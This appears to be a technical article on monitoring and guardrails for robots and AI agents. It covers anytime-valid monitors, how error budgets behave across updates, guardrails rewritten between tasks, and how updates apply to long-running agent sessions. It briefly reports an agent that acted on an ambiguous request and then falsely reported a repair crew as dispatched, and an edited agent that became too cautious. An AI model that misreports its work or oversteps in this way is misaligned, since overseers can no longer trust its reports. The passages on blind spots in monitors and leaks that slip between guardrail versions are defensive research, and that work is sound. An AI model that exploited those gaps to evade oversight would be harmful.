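Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, built an anytime-valid monitor for machines that move partly at random. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that gives each state a danger score. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set, and inside the safe set it does not rise on average:

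$$\mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t] \le B(x_t).$$

If all three conditions hold, a machine that starts at $x_0$ has at most a $B(x_0)$ chance of ever leaving the safe set. In the simplest example, the state is a number that must stay between $-1$ and $1$, and $B(x) = x^2$. A machine that starts at 0.4 then has at most a 16% chance of ever leaving.

Engineers often train the controller and the barrier as neural networks, using samples of the machine's behaviour. The condition on the average may then fail in states that the samples missed, or after the machine's surroundings change. The monitor tests this condition during the run by betting that the score will rise. It starts with $M_0 = 1$ and updates its winnings at each step:

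$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\bigr), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_t \le \frac{1}{B(x_t)}.$$

The monitor has to choose the bet $\lambda_t$ before the next state is known. The upper limit on the bet keeps $M$ from going negative. If the certificate is valid, no bet makes a profit on average. Statisticians call $M$ a test martingale if it stays level on average, and a test supermartingale if it may also fall. Ville's inequality limits how often such a process can get lucky:

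$$\mathbb{P}\Bigl(\sup_t M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\Bigr) \le \alpha.$$

A gambler who starts with 1 and quits on reaching $1/\alpha$ illustrates why. The game is not profitable, so the gambler's average final wealth is at most 1. If the chance of reaching $1/\alpha$ is $p$, then $p/\alpha \le 1$, so $p \le \alpha$. A monitor that raises an alarm when $M$ reaches 10 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever doing so while the certificate is valid.

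The choice of bets affects how quickly the monitor detects a bad certificate. With the largest allowed bet at every step, $M_t$ equals $B(x_t)/B(x_0)$. If the score falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and then climbs to 0.1, $M_t$ ends at 2, well short of an alarm. Betting nothing during the fall and the maximum during the climb would bring it to 10. Cao and colleagues approximate this by betting only when recent changes in the score add up to a rise. They tested the rule on a simulated system whose certificate had become invalid. From 80% of the starting states, the rule raised alarms in more than 5% of runs. Using the largest bet at every step did so from 18% of the starting states.

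### Stopping a faulty robot arm

The team also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm. The controller was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Its three tasks were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers introduced six faults and tested each one from ten starting positions per task, for 180 faulty runs. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints.

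The table shows how many of the 30 runs with each fault left the safe workspace.

| Fault | Without the stop | With the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Movement commands rotated by 90° | 12 | 2 |
| Rotated by 137° | 15 | 5 |
| Rotated by 180° | 24 | 5 |
| Rotated by 90°, small commands ignored | 12 | 0 |
| Constant push of 10 newtons | 0 | 0 |
| Constant push of 25 newtons | 20 | 7 |
| Total | 83 | 19 |

In many of the failures, the fault acted faster than the evidence could build up. The arm could leave the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or about two seconds, with the strong push on the drawer task and with the two larger rotations on the bowl task.

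The fall from 83 to 19 also depended on a relaxed false-alarm guarantee. To catch faults early, Cao and colleagues set a threshold that began at about 3.7 and rose to 10 by the end of the 300-step run. This raised the bound on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. When the threshold stayed at 10 throughout, 40 of the 180 runs left the workspace. None of the 30 runs without a fault raised an alarm, but 30 runs are too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely, since a true rate of nearly 10% could produce the same result.

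An alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction of danger. In another simulated system, 47% of runs raised an alarm but none left the safe set. A machine can also drift towards danger without raising an alarm if its movements remain consistent with the certificate.

### Error budgets across versions

Cao and colleagues update the barrier and the controller only between runs and reset $M$ to 1 at the start of the next run, so the guarantee covers each run separately. If an operator restarts the monitor during a run, the guarantee covers each version of the monitor separately, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole run can be much higher.

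Suppose $\alpha$ is 5% and the operator updates the monitor ten times, restarting it at the same level each time. Each restart has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one across the ten restarts can be as high as $10\alpha$, or 50%. Including the original version raises this limit to 55%. If false alarms were independent across the eleven versions and each version had exactly a 5% chance of one, the total would be about 43%.

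To keep the total below $\alpha$, the operator can divide it among the versions. One way is to give version $k$ a level of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n}\alpha_k = \alpha\Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{n+1}\Bigr) < \alpha .$$

Because $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, all but the first and last terms of the sum cancel. The operator doesn't need to know in advance how many versions there will be. But version $k$ can raise an alarm only once $M$ reaches $k(k+1)/\alpha$, so later versions are slower to detect a real problem. Cao and colleagues suggest two other divisions for use across runs, either an equal share for each of a fixed number of runs or a share that halves with each run.

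The next table shows three schemes applied to successive versions, with $\alpha$ at 5%. In this example, the certificate is wrong and the evidence grows by 5% per step.

| Level for version $k$ | Steps to alarm, version 1 | Version 10 | Version 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ every time | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| $\alpha/(k(k+1))$ | 76 | 158 | 251 |
| $\alpha/2^k$ | 76 | 204 | 1,483 |

Under $\alpha/(k(k+1))$, the delay grows slowly with the version number $k$ because evidence multiplies from step to step. Version 100 needs about 5,000 times as much evidence as version 1, but only a little over three times as many steps to gather it. That delay may still be too long for a robot arm that can leave its workspace in two seconds.

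*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses the same weights to combine evidence. Because the time of a change is unknown, its monitor starts a new test at every observation, adds up the weighted results and raises an alarm when the sum reaches $1/\alpha$. An operator could add up weighted results across versions in the same way, freezing each version's $M$ when the next one takes over. This would raise an alarm at least as early as separate tests would, and evidence against old versions would still count. However, the alarm would not identify which version was at fault.

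Developers of medical software face a similar problem when deciding whether to release an update. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a rule that compares each update with the latest approved version. Each test has its own 5% significance level and tolerates a drop in accuracy of up to five percentage points. Each proposed update lowered one of two accuracy measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the measures switching roles from one update to the next. If the rule approved eight such updates in a row, both measures would fall by five points, although no single update exceeded the tolerance.

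One of their remedies compares each update with every version approved so far and limits the total error budget within a moving window. An update's share becomes available again once the update leaves the window, so later updates do not run out of budget. A monitor could also use a moving window. With a level of $\alpha/15$ for every version, the false-alarm chance would stay below $\alpha$ over any 15 consecutive versions, and every version would need 117 steps in the table's example. However, this would not limit the total over the monitor's whole life.

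### When the evidence can carry over

Restarting also discards evidence against a wrong certificate. If that evidence grows by 5% per step and the alarm threshold is 20, an operator who restarts the monitor every 50 steps will never get an alarm.

If an update changes only how the monitor bets, the operator can keep the old $M$ and continue multiplying. The average of the next value, given everything seen so far, is

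$$\mathbb{E}[M_{t+1}\mid \text{past}] = M_t\,\bigl(1+\lambda_t\,\mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1})-B(x_t)\mid\text{past}]\bigr) \le M_t$$

for any permitted bet that depends only on the past. The new rule can therefore be entirely different from the old one without using up any of the error budget. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) takes this a long way, since its procedure allows the model behind the bets to be retrained from scratch after every observation while the evidence continues to accumulate.

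The new rule must bet only on data that was not used to design it. If an engineer designs a rule using the last hour's data and then recalculates $M$ over that hour with the new rule, Ville's inequality no longer applies. Someone who has already seen seven coin tosses can "bet" on them correctly and multiply their money by 128, even though the coin is fair.

Retraining the barrier or the controller is a bigger change because it changes the hypothesis. The monitor tests whether a particular barrier's score rises on average under a particular controller. A new controller can lead from the same state to different next states, and a new barrier gives the same states different scores. Evidence about the old pair is therefore of little use in judging whether the new pair is valid.

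Carrying $M$ over can therefore make a false alarm against the new version more likely. Suppose $M$ has reached 16 against a faulty controller, with the alarm set at 20, and the operator installs a sound one. The new controller's certificate is valid, but $M$ needs to grow by only a quarter to set off the alarm, and Ville's inequality now guarantees only that the chance of this is at most $16/20$, or 80%. Carrying $M$ over can also delay a warranted alarm. If $M$ had fallen to 0.1 under a sound controller, it would have to grow 200-fold to set off the alarm against a faulty successor, while a fresh monitor starting at 1 would have to grow only 20-fold.

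The combined product still tests a broader hypothesis, that every version's certificate was valid while it was in use, and the 5% limit holds for that hypothesis. This test may suit an operator auditing the whole session, but deciding whether to stop the new controller requires evidence about the new version alone.

Replacing the barrier can also create false evidence. Suppose a state scores 0.1 under the old barrier and 0.3 under the new one. If the software subtracts the old score from the new one at the changeover, it records a rise of 0.2 although the machine has not moved. With a bet of 10, this triples $M$. To avoid this, the monitor has to calculate both scores in each difference with the same barrier.

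The safety guarantee also changes, even if the new barrier is valid. From the changeover onwards, the new certificate limits the chance of leaving the safe set to 30%, compared with 10% under the old one. Checking this bound is the probabilistic version of checking that a machine is inside the new backup's recoverable set.

### Thresholds set on filtered traffic

Unlike the barrier test, many monitors need a sample of normal behaviour. Their designers choose a threshold by scoring past traffic, and the resulting error rate applies only if future traffic is exchangeable with that sample, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), which covers filters for robots, bounds missed hazards on the conditions that the scoring system is fixed before calibration and that the hazards used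 for calibration are exchangeable with those met in use.

Traffic that an old filter has already screened may not meet the second condition. For example, a company wants a new filter to block 1% of harmless requests, and sets its threshold using requests that the old filter let through. This sample leaves out the harmless requests that the old filter wrongly blocked. Suppose these make up 5% of all harmless requests and, because they look suspicious, the new filter would block 30% of them. Once the new filter is working alone, its false-positive rate is

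$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 2.45\%,$$

more than twice the target.

The sample can also make a monitor too lenient. Attacks that the old filter missed are still in the log, and if nobody labels them, the new monitor treats them as normal. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a related problem with a monitor that watches for a safety classifier's errors. When they added one new kind of attack to otherwise clean traffic, the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when attacks made up 11.5% of the traffic. They then ran several attack campaigns one after another, repairing the system after each alarm and recalibrating the monitor on traffic that included the latest attack. In the longest sequence, attack material eventually made up more than half of the reference traffic. Two of the five sequences ended with a campaign that raised no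 alarm.

The operator can avoid part of the problem by running the new filter in the background on all requests, including those that the old filter blocks. This works for a filter that checks prompts, but a filter that checks replies has nothing to score when the old filter stops the model from replying. The operator would have to generate those replies in a test environment.

Exchangeability can fail even without a filter. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied forecasting systems that update themselves using their own errors, with a monitor reading the same errors. At a nominal level of 5%, the monitor raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs on uncorrupted data. One cause was overlap between forecasts. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the outcomes used to score them. In a controlled test with no real change, this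 overlap alone raised false alarms from two or three in 60 runs to 58 or 59. A monitor that rescores a whole conversation at every turn could have the same problem, since most of the text is the same each time.

Updating a model can also hide real changes. In Han and colleagues' tests, the system adapted to a lasting change within one forecast length. After that, its errors showed little sign of the change, while those of an unmodified copy stayed high. An operator who often retrains a model could therefore keep an unmodified copy running so that the monitor can compare the two.

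### Suspending an agent to rebuild its baseline

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a strict rule for AI agents at financial institutions. Their monitor converts each written chain of reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average vector from approved test runs is the baseline, and the monitor measures how far the average of the latest 100 runs has moved from it. When a provider changes the underlying model, the institution has to:

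1. suspend the agent at once;
2. discard the baseline and the stored production runs;
3. test the agent again, build a new baseline and recalculate the threshold;
4. return the agent to service only if it passes.

Agents in the two higher-risk tiers cannot be exempted. The highest tier needs at least 500 test runs for its baseline, and people must review at least 10% of them.

Discarding the baseline is right, because a new model may word its reasoning differently while doing the same work. Recalculating the threshold also matters. Narayanan and Nagaraj found that a common shortcut, splitting the test runs in half and comparing the halves, flagged about 90% of unchanged highest-tier agents because it did not account for the extra noise in an average of only 100 runs.

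The rebuilt monitor still lacks an anytime-valid guarantee. Its 5% false-positive rate for the highest tier applies to each monitoring window. If the windows were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would exceed 50% after 14 windows. The effect of a false flag is limited because a small deviation leads to human review first, and only a large or persistent one takes the agent out of service.

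A new baseline also records whatever the new model does. If the model reasons badly but consistently, later runs will match the baseline and the monitor will detect no drift. The behavioural tests and the human review have to catch the bad reasoning. The evidence for the design is thin, since the simulation used artificial vectors in place of a language model's reasoning and did not include a model change.

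Suspending the agent has drawbacks that the proposal doesn't account for. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer accounts could leave them split between two databases, and 500 test runs may take days if each is long. If the provider offers both models for a time, the institution could build the new baseline while the old model is still working, then switch models between tasks. Immediate suspension makes more sense when the provider has already changed the model without notice and the agent can make payments or trades.

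The monitor may also be a language-model judge that its provider updates without notice. Li tested a way to detect this while the system keeps running. The operator keeps a fixed set of 200 examples with human scores, and the current judge rescores one of them after every five ordinary items. An anytime-valid test tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. Changes in the product cannot affect the fixed examples, so a growing gap means the judge has changed.

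When Li replaced the judge with another version, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With only 50 examples, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in four of 60 runs on each dataset. Even with the larger set, detection took a median of about 500 items or more, and until then the changed judge kept scoring the sample of items the monitor sent it. The method therefore suits a quality monitor better than one that has to stop a payment. After an alarm, the operator still has to recalibrate the thresholds that depend on the judge.

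## Guardrails that are rewritten between an agent's tasks

An operator who updates a monitor ten times can divide an error budget among the versions. But some guardrails, the safety filters around AI agents, now change after every task, and a language model often proposes the change. Operators can't repeat a full safety evaluation that often, so they need quicker checks to decide which updates to accept.

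Four systems from autumn 2026 show the range of such checks. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses formal rules that a language model revises between batches of agent actions. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) revises written safety advice after every task and retrains a classifier less often. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how each customer-facing agent at Uber has its own lists of what to allow and block. *Safe Personal RSI* (Pei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests edits to the instructions of Kicker, a personal health assistant, so the update changes the agent rather than its filter.

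| System | What changes | When | Evidence | What must pass first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEPA | Rules that allow or refuse actions | After each batch of actions | Correct decisions for about half the batch | Checks for form and conflicts, then a good record for each rule |
| SafeCoEvo | Written advice and a classifier | Advice after each task, classifier after 512 tasks | Each task's record and outcome | A format check for advice, 200 validation tasks for the classifier |
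| Persona Guardrail | Lists of allowed and blocked requests and replies | When the product changes, or errors or new attacks appear | Errors that reviewers have confirmed | Three test sets, human review, shadow testing, limited release |
| Safe Personal RSI | The agent's instructions | When developers propose an edit | Repeated runs of 16 test cases | Limits on risk and on lost usefulness |

### Rules that cannot contradict each other

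VEPA uses a language model to turn each action into a record with fixed fields, such as the type of data, the recipient and whether the user authorised the action. A rule lists conditions on these fields and a decision for actions that meet them. For example, a rule might refuse any action that sends confidential data outside the company. If no rule applies, the policy abstains and a fallback, such as a language-model judge, decides.

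After each batch, a larger model receives the policy's mistakes and proposes up to 30 patches, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. Ordinary software rejects any patch that leaves a rule badly formed or two rules in conflict. VEPA then chooses the remaining patch that best balances repairing mistakes with preserving correct decisions.

Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and some possible record meets the conditions of both. A policy is therefore free of conflicts if, for every pair of rules $r$ and $r'$,

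$$d_r \neq d_{r'} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Scope}(r) \cap \text{Scope}(r') = \varnothing,$$

where $d_r$ is the rule's decision and $\text{Scope}(r)$ is the set of records that meet its conditions. Each field has a fixed list of values, so the software can check this exactly.

VEPA also estimates a new rule's error rate from past actions and activates the rule only if the median estimate is 5% or less. To qualify, a rule needs 13 correct decisions if it has made no errors and about 32 if it has made one. If later evidence goes against an active rule, VEPA deactivates it.

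The proof that the active rules never conflict is an induction:

1. The first policy is well formed and free of conflicts. VEPA starts with no rules, so this is trivially true.
2. Each later policy replaces the one before it only after passing both checks, so it has the same two properties.
3. The active rules are a subset of a checked policy. Leaving out a rule cannot make another rule badly formed or create an overlap between the rules that remain.

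At every stage, then, a given record gets at most one decision from the active rules.

### What the induction leaves out

Removing a rule creates no conflict among the remaining rules, but it can change which actions are allowed. Suppose a rule blocks all emails that send confidential data outside the company. The company's auditors legitimately receive such emails, so feedback counts against the rule and VEPA deactivates it. An email that sends confidential data to a stranger now goes to the fallback, which may allow it.

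VEPA is designed to limit such changes but still allows them. In a test that combined three sets of recorded agent runs, 3.8% of VEPA's previously correct decisions became wrong after updates. The figure was 8.5% for LiSA, a guardrail that stores its lessons in ordinary language, and 12.7% for RIPPER, an older method of learning rules from examples.

The induction also applies to each version separately and does not cover a history that several versions checked, so a leak like the one from A to C is still possible. An agent could copy confidential files to a shared folder under version 4 and give contractors access to that folder under version 5, although neither version allows both steps. The experiments could not reveal this problem because VEPA reduced each recorded run to a single event that one version checked.

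Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that even a fixed VEPA policy may not capture requirements that span several steps, such as Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file. The guarantee also applies only after the record exists, so the language model that fills in the fields can still make a mistake or be misled by an attacker's wording.

The evidence requirement is fairly weak. A rule that is wrong 10% of the time has a roughly 25% chance ($0.9^{13}$) of getting its first 13 decisions right. VEPA may also test a rule on the same examples it was based on, and it repeats the test as feedback arrives. Nguyen and colleagues therefore do not claim an error guarantee for the whole deployment.

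VEPA still performed well in the combined test, with a final F1 score of 0.86. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. LiSA scored 0.80, RIPPER 0.79 and AGrail, which maintains a safety checklist, 0.78. These scores include only actions that VEPA's active rules covered, which may favour VEPA because it activates only rules with a good record. However, VEPA also scored highest on all actions when a language model handled those its rules did not cover. Removing the conflict and form checks lowered a related score by 0.13, compared with 0.03 for removing the evidence requirement.

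### Waiting for the task to end

SafeCoEvo changes its safeguards only between tasks because it cannot determine whether a task ended safely until the task is over. A language model then reads the task's record and outcome, and may edit the written advice for later tasks. This advice includes general instructions, lessons from experience, procedures and limits on the agent's authority.

In one test, a user asked an agent to deal with power cuts in the north of a city. The agent noted that it could not tell which power grid the user meant, but sent a repair crew to one anyway. It then reported the crew as dispatched, although its final check showed otherwise. The new advice for later agents was to resolve that kind of uncertainty before acting on critical infrastructure, and to report what their checks show.

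The classifier, which Cheng and colleagues call the guard, labels requests, actions and tool results as safe or unsafe. It learns from many separate judgements, so they retrained it only after 512 tasks. They then used the validation tasks to choose among training checkpoints. Results on those tasks worsened after the thirteenth round of training, even though the training loss stayed low.

Updating between tasks, like pinning, also keeps one version in place throughout each task. But files and permissions from one task may remain during the next, so the shared-folder leak could happen across two tasks.

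The main experiment ran 1,024 tasks in a fixed order, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The guard's retraining affected only the second half.

| Safeguard | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| Fixed guard | 28.1% | 26.8% |
| SHE, an earlier system that updates written safeguards | 24.1% | 63.9% |
| SafeCoEvo without updates | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| SafeCoEvo, advice updated | 18.0% | 75.2% |
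| SafeCoEvo, advice and guard updated | 14.0% | 76.1% |

Most of the gain came from the advice, which is also the part checked least rigorously. The software confirms that an edit has the right format but does not rerun earlier tasks to see whether the edit worsens performance on them.

A test on 300 new tasks suggests that updating a guard's advice can reduce some kinds of unsafe outcomes while increasing others. After the update, unsafe outcomes fell from 20% to zero on the 200 tasks that involved attacks, but rose from 17% to 23% on the 100 tasks that tested general safety. The overall rate fell from 19% to 7.7%, so an operator who looked only at the total would have missed the increase. The six extra failures could be due to chance, and the rate on the general safety tasks returned to 17% after the guard was trained further on all 1,024 tasks.

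### Testing a frozen copy on live traffic

Uber's guardrail uses one language model for many agents. For each request and reply, the model reads the relevant agent's lists and outputs "allow" or "block". Changing a list can alter these decisions without retraining, so accidental edits are risky.

To prevent this, the system copies an agent's lists into a frozen snapshot, and later edits to the originals do not affect it. Anyone who wants to change lists in use has to clone them and edit the clone. The new snapshot then goes through four stages:

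1. **Offline tests.** The snapshot must meet set thresholds on clear-cut cases, on attacks and difficult cases, and on samples of live traffic. Uber keeps the examples that prompted the change separate from those that test it.
2. **Human review.** A reviewer independent of the proposal has to approve it. The software that proposes changes cannot approve them or alter the test labels.
3. **Shadow testing.** The new snapshot judges a sample of live traffic, but the old one still makes the decisions.
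4. **Limited release.** The new snapshot makes real decisions for part of the traffic, as in a staged rollout. If results get worse, Uber goes back to the old one.

Because the same snapshot passes through every stage, the lists that go live are the lists that Uber tested.

When the two snapshots disagree during shadow testing, either could be wrong. A stronger model therefore judges unlabelled examples without access to the guardrail's decision. People review the cases where this model and the guardrail disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, since both can make the same mistake.

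Shadow testing cannot show how people would react to the new decisions. If only the new snapshot would block an attacker's request, the agent still answers it, so the test does not show how the attacker would rephrase the request after a refusal.

The guardrail judges each message separately, so replacing a snapshot during a conversation does not lose any running count. For the same reason, the guardrail offers no guarantee about the conversation as a whole, and Pal and colleagues do not claim protection against attacks spread over several turns. Uber records the policy version with each decision, so an auditor can find out which rules applied to each message.

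Pal and colleagues tested different kinds of lists on 2,000 messages to and from four kinds of agent, for office work, team chat, banking and travel.

| What the model receives | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| A list of allowed requests and replies | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| A list of blocked requests and replies | 49.0% | 8.7% |
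| The revised list plus the blocked list | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The revision drew on errors from the same messages used to test it, which could exaggerate its benefit. But when the researchers tested each revision on messages it had not drawn on, accuracy still rose from 91.9% to 96.1% and then to 96.7%.

A central list of attack patterns could weaken the protection that snapshots give, because every agent uses the list and a new entry takes effect everywhere. Pal and colleagues do not say whether each snapshot contains its own copy. If snapshots only refer to the central list, one edit could change every agent's guardrail without new tests of each combination. In the experiment, adding a blocked list more than doubled the share of legitimate messages that the guardrail stopped.

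### Keeping the current version

The procedure for Kicker compares the agent's proposed instructions with its current ones before anyone uses them. It repeats failing cases, undoes parts of the edit to find the cause, and attempts up to two repairs. The result must then pass an admission test. If it fails, the current instructions stay in use. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which here means only edits to the agent's instructions.)

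Pei and colleagues first tried two deliberately risky edits with three models. One encouraged the agent to accept reasonable offers on the owner's behalf. The other also pushed it to clear the inbox, share whatever details a sender requested and stop asking questions. The procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 because of risk and 8 because the edit made the agent less useful.

With Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, the original instructions led to violations in 21 of 140 attack runs. Adopting the edits without testing them would have raised the count to 39 or 55. Rejecting them kept it at 21, but a handwritten rule about the owner's authority lowered it to 17.

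The same edit could be tried up to four times, and each attempt gave it another chance to pass by mistake, just as each restart of a monitor adds to the chance of a false alarm.

None of the 20 repairs that added standard clauses worked. In a separate experiment, a language model rewrote the riskier edit for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Violations fell from 9 of 84 attack runs to none, and the agent completed all 87 test runs safely, up from 78. A handwritten rule produced the same results.

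The admission test can also pass an edit that makes an agent too cautious. It approved a repair for another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but in the final evaluation the repaired agent failed the only task in which the owner had authorised it to share health information. The development tests included just one such task and 15 attacks.

### When the worst risk improves and another gets worse

The admission test for Kicker sorts violations into five categories and calculates the share of test runs, $\hat R_j$, with a violation in category $j$. Its risk check requires

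$$\max_j \hat R_j(\text{new}) \le 10\% \quad\text{and}\quad \max_j \hat R_j(\text{new}) \le \max_j \hat R_j(\text{current}).$$

Only the worst category in each version counts, so another category can get worse, as Pei and colleagues acknowledge. The following example uses invented figures for 100 runs of each version.

| Violation | Current instructions | Proposed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised commitments | 8 | 4 |
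| Misleading reports | 3 | 2 |
| Privacy oversharing | 1 | 6 |
| Unauthorised disclosure | 0 | 0 |
| Confusion about who gave an instruction | 0 | 0 |
| **Worst category** | **8** | **6** |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** |

The update passes because the worst figure falls from 8% to 6%, even though the assistant now overshares private information six times as often. The usefulness score counts any run with a violation as a failure, so it might reveal a rise in the total, but here the total stays the same. A separate veto applies only to confirmed failures in cases that test for unauthorised disclosure.

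Checking every category separately would stop this update but could block many harmless ones. If each of five categories independently has a 30% chance of looking worse by luck, a test that allows no increase would reject 83% of updates that make no real difference. Allowing a small increase in each category would help, provided there are enough runs to tell a real increase from chance. For oversharing health information, the operator could keep the allowed increase close to zero and accept that some good updates will fail.

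VEPA has a similar weakness when it chooses between patches, because its scores combine all kinds of risk. It could choose a patch that corrects many minor mistakes but starts allowing a few password thefts.

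## Sessions that do not end: updates to long-running agents

SafeCoEvo and VEPA update their safeguards between tasks. An agent that watches a mailbox or buys a company's supplies may work for months without a clear break between tasks. Its operator has to either change the safeguards during the session or keep the old ones.

Claude Managed Agents is a service on which Anthropic's customers run agents of this kind. Its sessions run for a long time, resume after pauses, and keep their conversation history and working files on Anthropic's servers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. Anthropic's *Session operations* states that a session goes idle when it completes its work, waits for more, and terminates only after an unrecoverable error or when the customer archives it.

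### What an operator can change

The operator here is the customer who builds the agent. Anthropic's *Define your agent* describes an agent as a saved configuration of a model, a system prompt and a set of tools, with each change creating a new numbered version. According to Anthropic's *Start a session*, a new session uses the latest version unless the operator specifies another. The session keeps its own copy of the agent, so later versions do not affect it.

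The operator can still change parts of that copy.

| Part of the session | Can the operator change it later? |
|---|---|
| Model | No |
| Configured system prompt | No, but with some models the operator can append instructions |
| Skills, which are packaged instructions for particular subjects | No |
| Tools, and the outside servers that supply some of them | Yes |
| Permission policy for each tool | Yes |
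| Web domains that the agent may visit | Yes |
| Cap on the session's running cost | Yes, but only if the session started with one |

Here the operator can replace much of the filter while the model and its original instructions stay the same. Simplex is the reverse, since engineers replace the controller and keep the filter.

A permission policy can approve every use of a tool or require the user's confirmation. With the "auto" option, Anthropic's server evaluates each call. Anthropic could presumably change how the server does this without the operator updating anything.

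Each update applies to one session, so an operator with a thousand sessions has to make a thousand updates. A new list of tools replaces the old one, so to tighten one permission, the operator has to read the current list, edit it and send the whole list back. If two administrators do this at once, the second can erase the first one's restriction without noticing. Anthropic guards against this for edits to an agent by asking for the version number the editor started from. Anthropic's *Update Session* lists no such parameter for edits to a session.

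The cost cap avoids the export counter's problem of restarting at zero, because the running total carries over when the cap changes. Anthropic rejects a new cap that the session has already reached. Changing or removing the cap restarts any work that had paused at the old one, so an operator who also plans to tighten permissions should tighten them first. The cap limits only the cost of running the session, not the agent's purchases.

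### Why the session has to be idle

An operator can change tools and permissions only while the session is idle. If the agent is working, the operator sends an interrupt and waits. An open workflow run, which can continue while the session is idle, also blocks the change. Interrupting the session doesn't end the run, so the operator has to wait for it to finish or send a message asking the agent to stop it.

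Anthropic gives no reason for this rule, but it resembles waiting for quiescence. The rule should also make a change less likely to leave a job half-finished, as happened in the database migration.

The rule could cause trouble in an emergency. If the agent is following an attacker's instructions, it may ignore a request to stop its workflow run. The operator would then have to cut off its access from outside, for example by revoking the passwords and keys its tools use.

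Idle is also a weaker condition than quiescent. A session counts as idle while it waits for a user to approve a tool call or for the operator's own software to carry out a custom tool call, such as a payment. Under the documented rules, the operator could therefore change the permissions after the agent has requested an action and before anyone has answered. Anthropic doesn't say whether the old or the new permissions apply to the waiting request. The operator can avoid the question by settling such requests before changing the permissions. According to Anthropic, the notice that a session has gone idle lists the tool calls that need confirmation, and the operator can deny each one with an explanation.

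### How often idle moments occur

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 35,037 sessions of a commercial coding agent over 24 hours. The median session spent 20% of its lifetime running the model or its tools, and 70% of sessions spent less than half. Idle periods ranged from seconds to whole nights, but most lasted between one and ten minutes.

An update that arrives at a random moment therefore has an 80% chance of arriving while the median session is idle. If the session is active, the wait for an idle period should usually be short. Active and idle periods alternate, so if a session is idle 80% of the time, its active periods are on average a quarter as long as its idle ones. If the idle periods average five minutes, the active ones average 75 seconds.

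Safe moments are rarer than these figures suggest, because Chang and colleagues count a session as idle while it waits for an approval or a subagent's result. Many of the pauses came from people taking time to reply, so an unattended agent would have fewer of them. A 24-hour trace also cannot show how a session behaves over several months. Anthropic reports the active time and total age of each Managed Agents session, so operators can check their own.

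Chang and colleagues suggest a separate "waiting" status that records, where possible, what will make the session resume. They want it so servers can free memory during long pauses. It would also help with updates, because an operator could tell a session waiting for its next instruction from one waiting for a payment to go through.

### Why old versions never drain

Anthropic dealt with an easier version of this problem in 2025. Its Claude Research feature uses several agents to answer a question, and a software release could arrive while they were still working. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran the old and new versions side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one, so that agents already at work could finish. Facebook's Sigma updates its spam rules in much the same way, and both methods rely on the old work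 eventually ending.

Other platforms let the operator choose between pinning and automatic upgrades. Snowflake's *Cortex Agent versioning* describes fixed versions of an agent and labels, such as "production", that the operator can attach to one of them. A program set to use a fixed version stays on it, while a program set to use "production" gets whichever version has that label. Temporal, a system for running long workflows, can similarly keep a workflow on the version it started with or move it to each new one. Automatic upgrades make more work for the programmer, who has to keep the new code compatible with what the old code did, because Temporal restores a workflow by running its code against a record of past events.

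If sessions never end, pinning leaves most of them on the old version for a very long time. Suppose an operator starts new sessions at a steady rate and pins each one. If sessions last for a time $m$ on average, and are equally likely to end at any age, the share still on the old version at time $t$ after an update is

$$f(t) = e^{-t/m}.$$

For sessions that last an hour on average, about six in a million are still on the old version after 12 hours. If no session ever ends, and the operator had been starting them for a time $T$ before the update, the share is

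$$f(t) = \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

An operator who updates a filter after a year would still have 92% of sessions on the old version a month later and 50% a year later. If the operator released a new version every month, 24 versions would be running after two years. Attackers may have known the weaknesses of the oldest versions for most of that time.

Withdrawing a faulty version of an agent doesn't necessarily stop it from running. If an operator archives an agent in Managed Agents, nobody can start new sessions with it, but existing sessions continue. An agent that delegates work to other agents keeps using the versions it was set up with until somebody updates it. To be sure no session still uses an old filter, an operator needs a list of every live session and the settings it is running with.

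### What the agent still remembers

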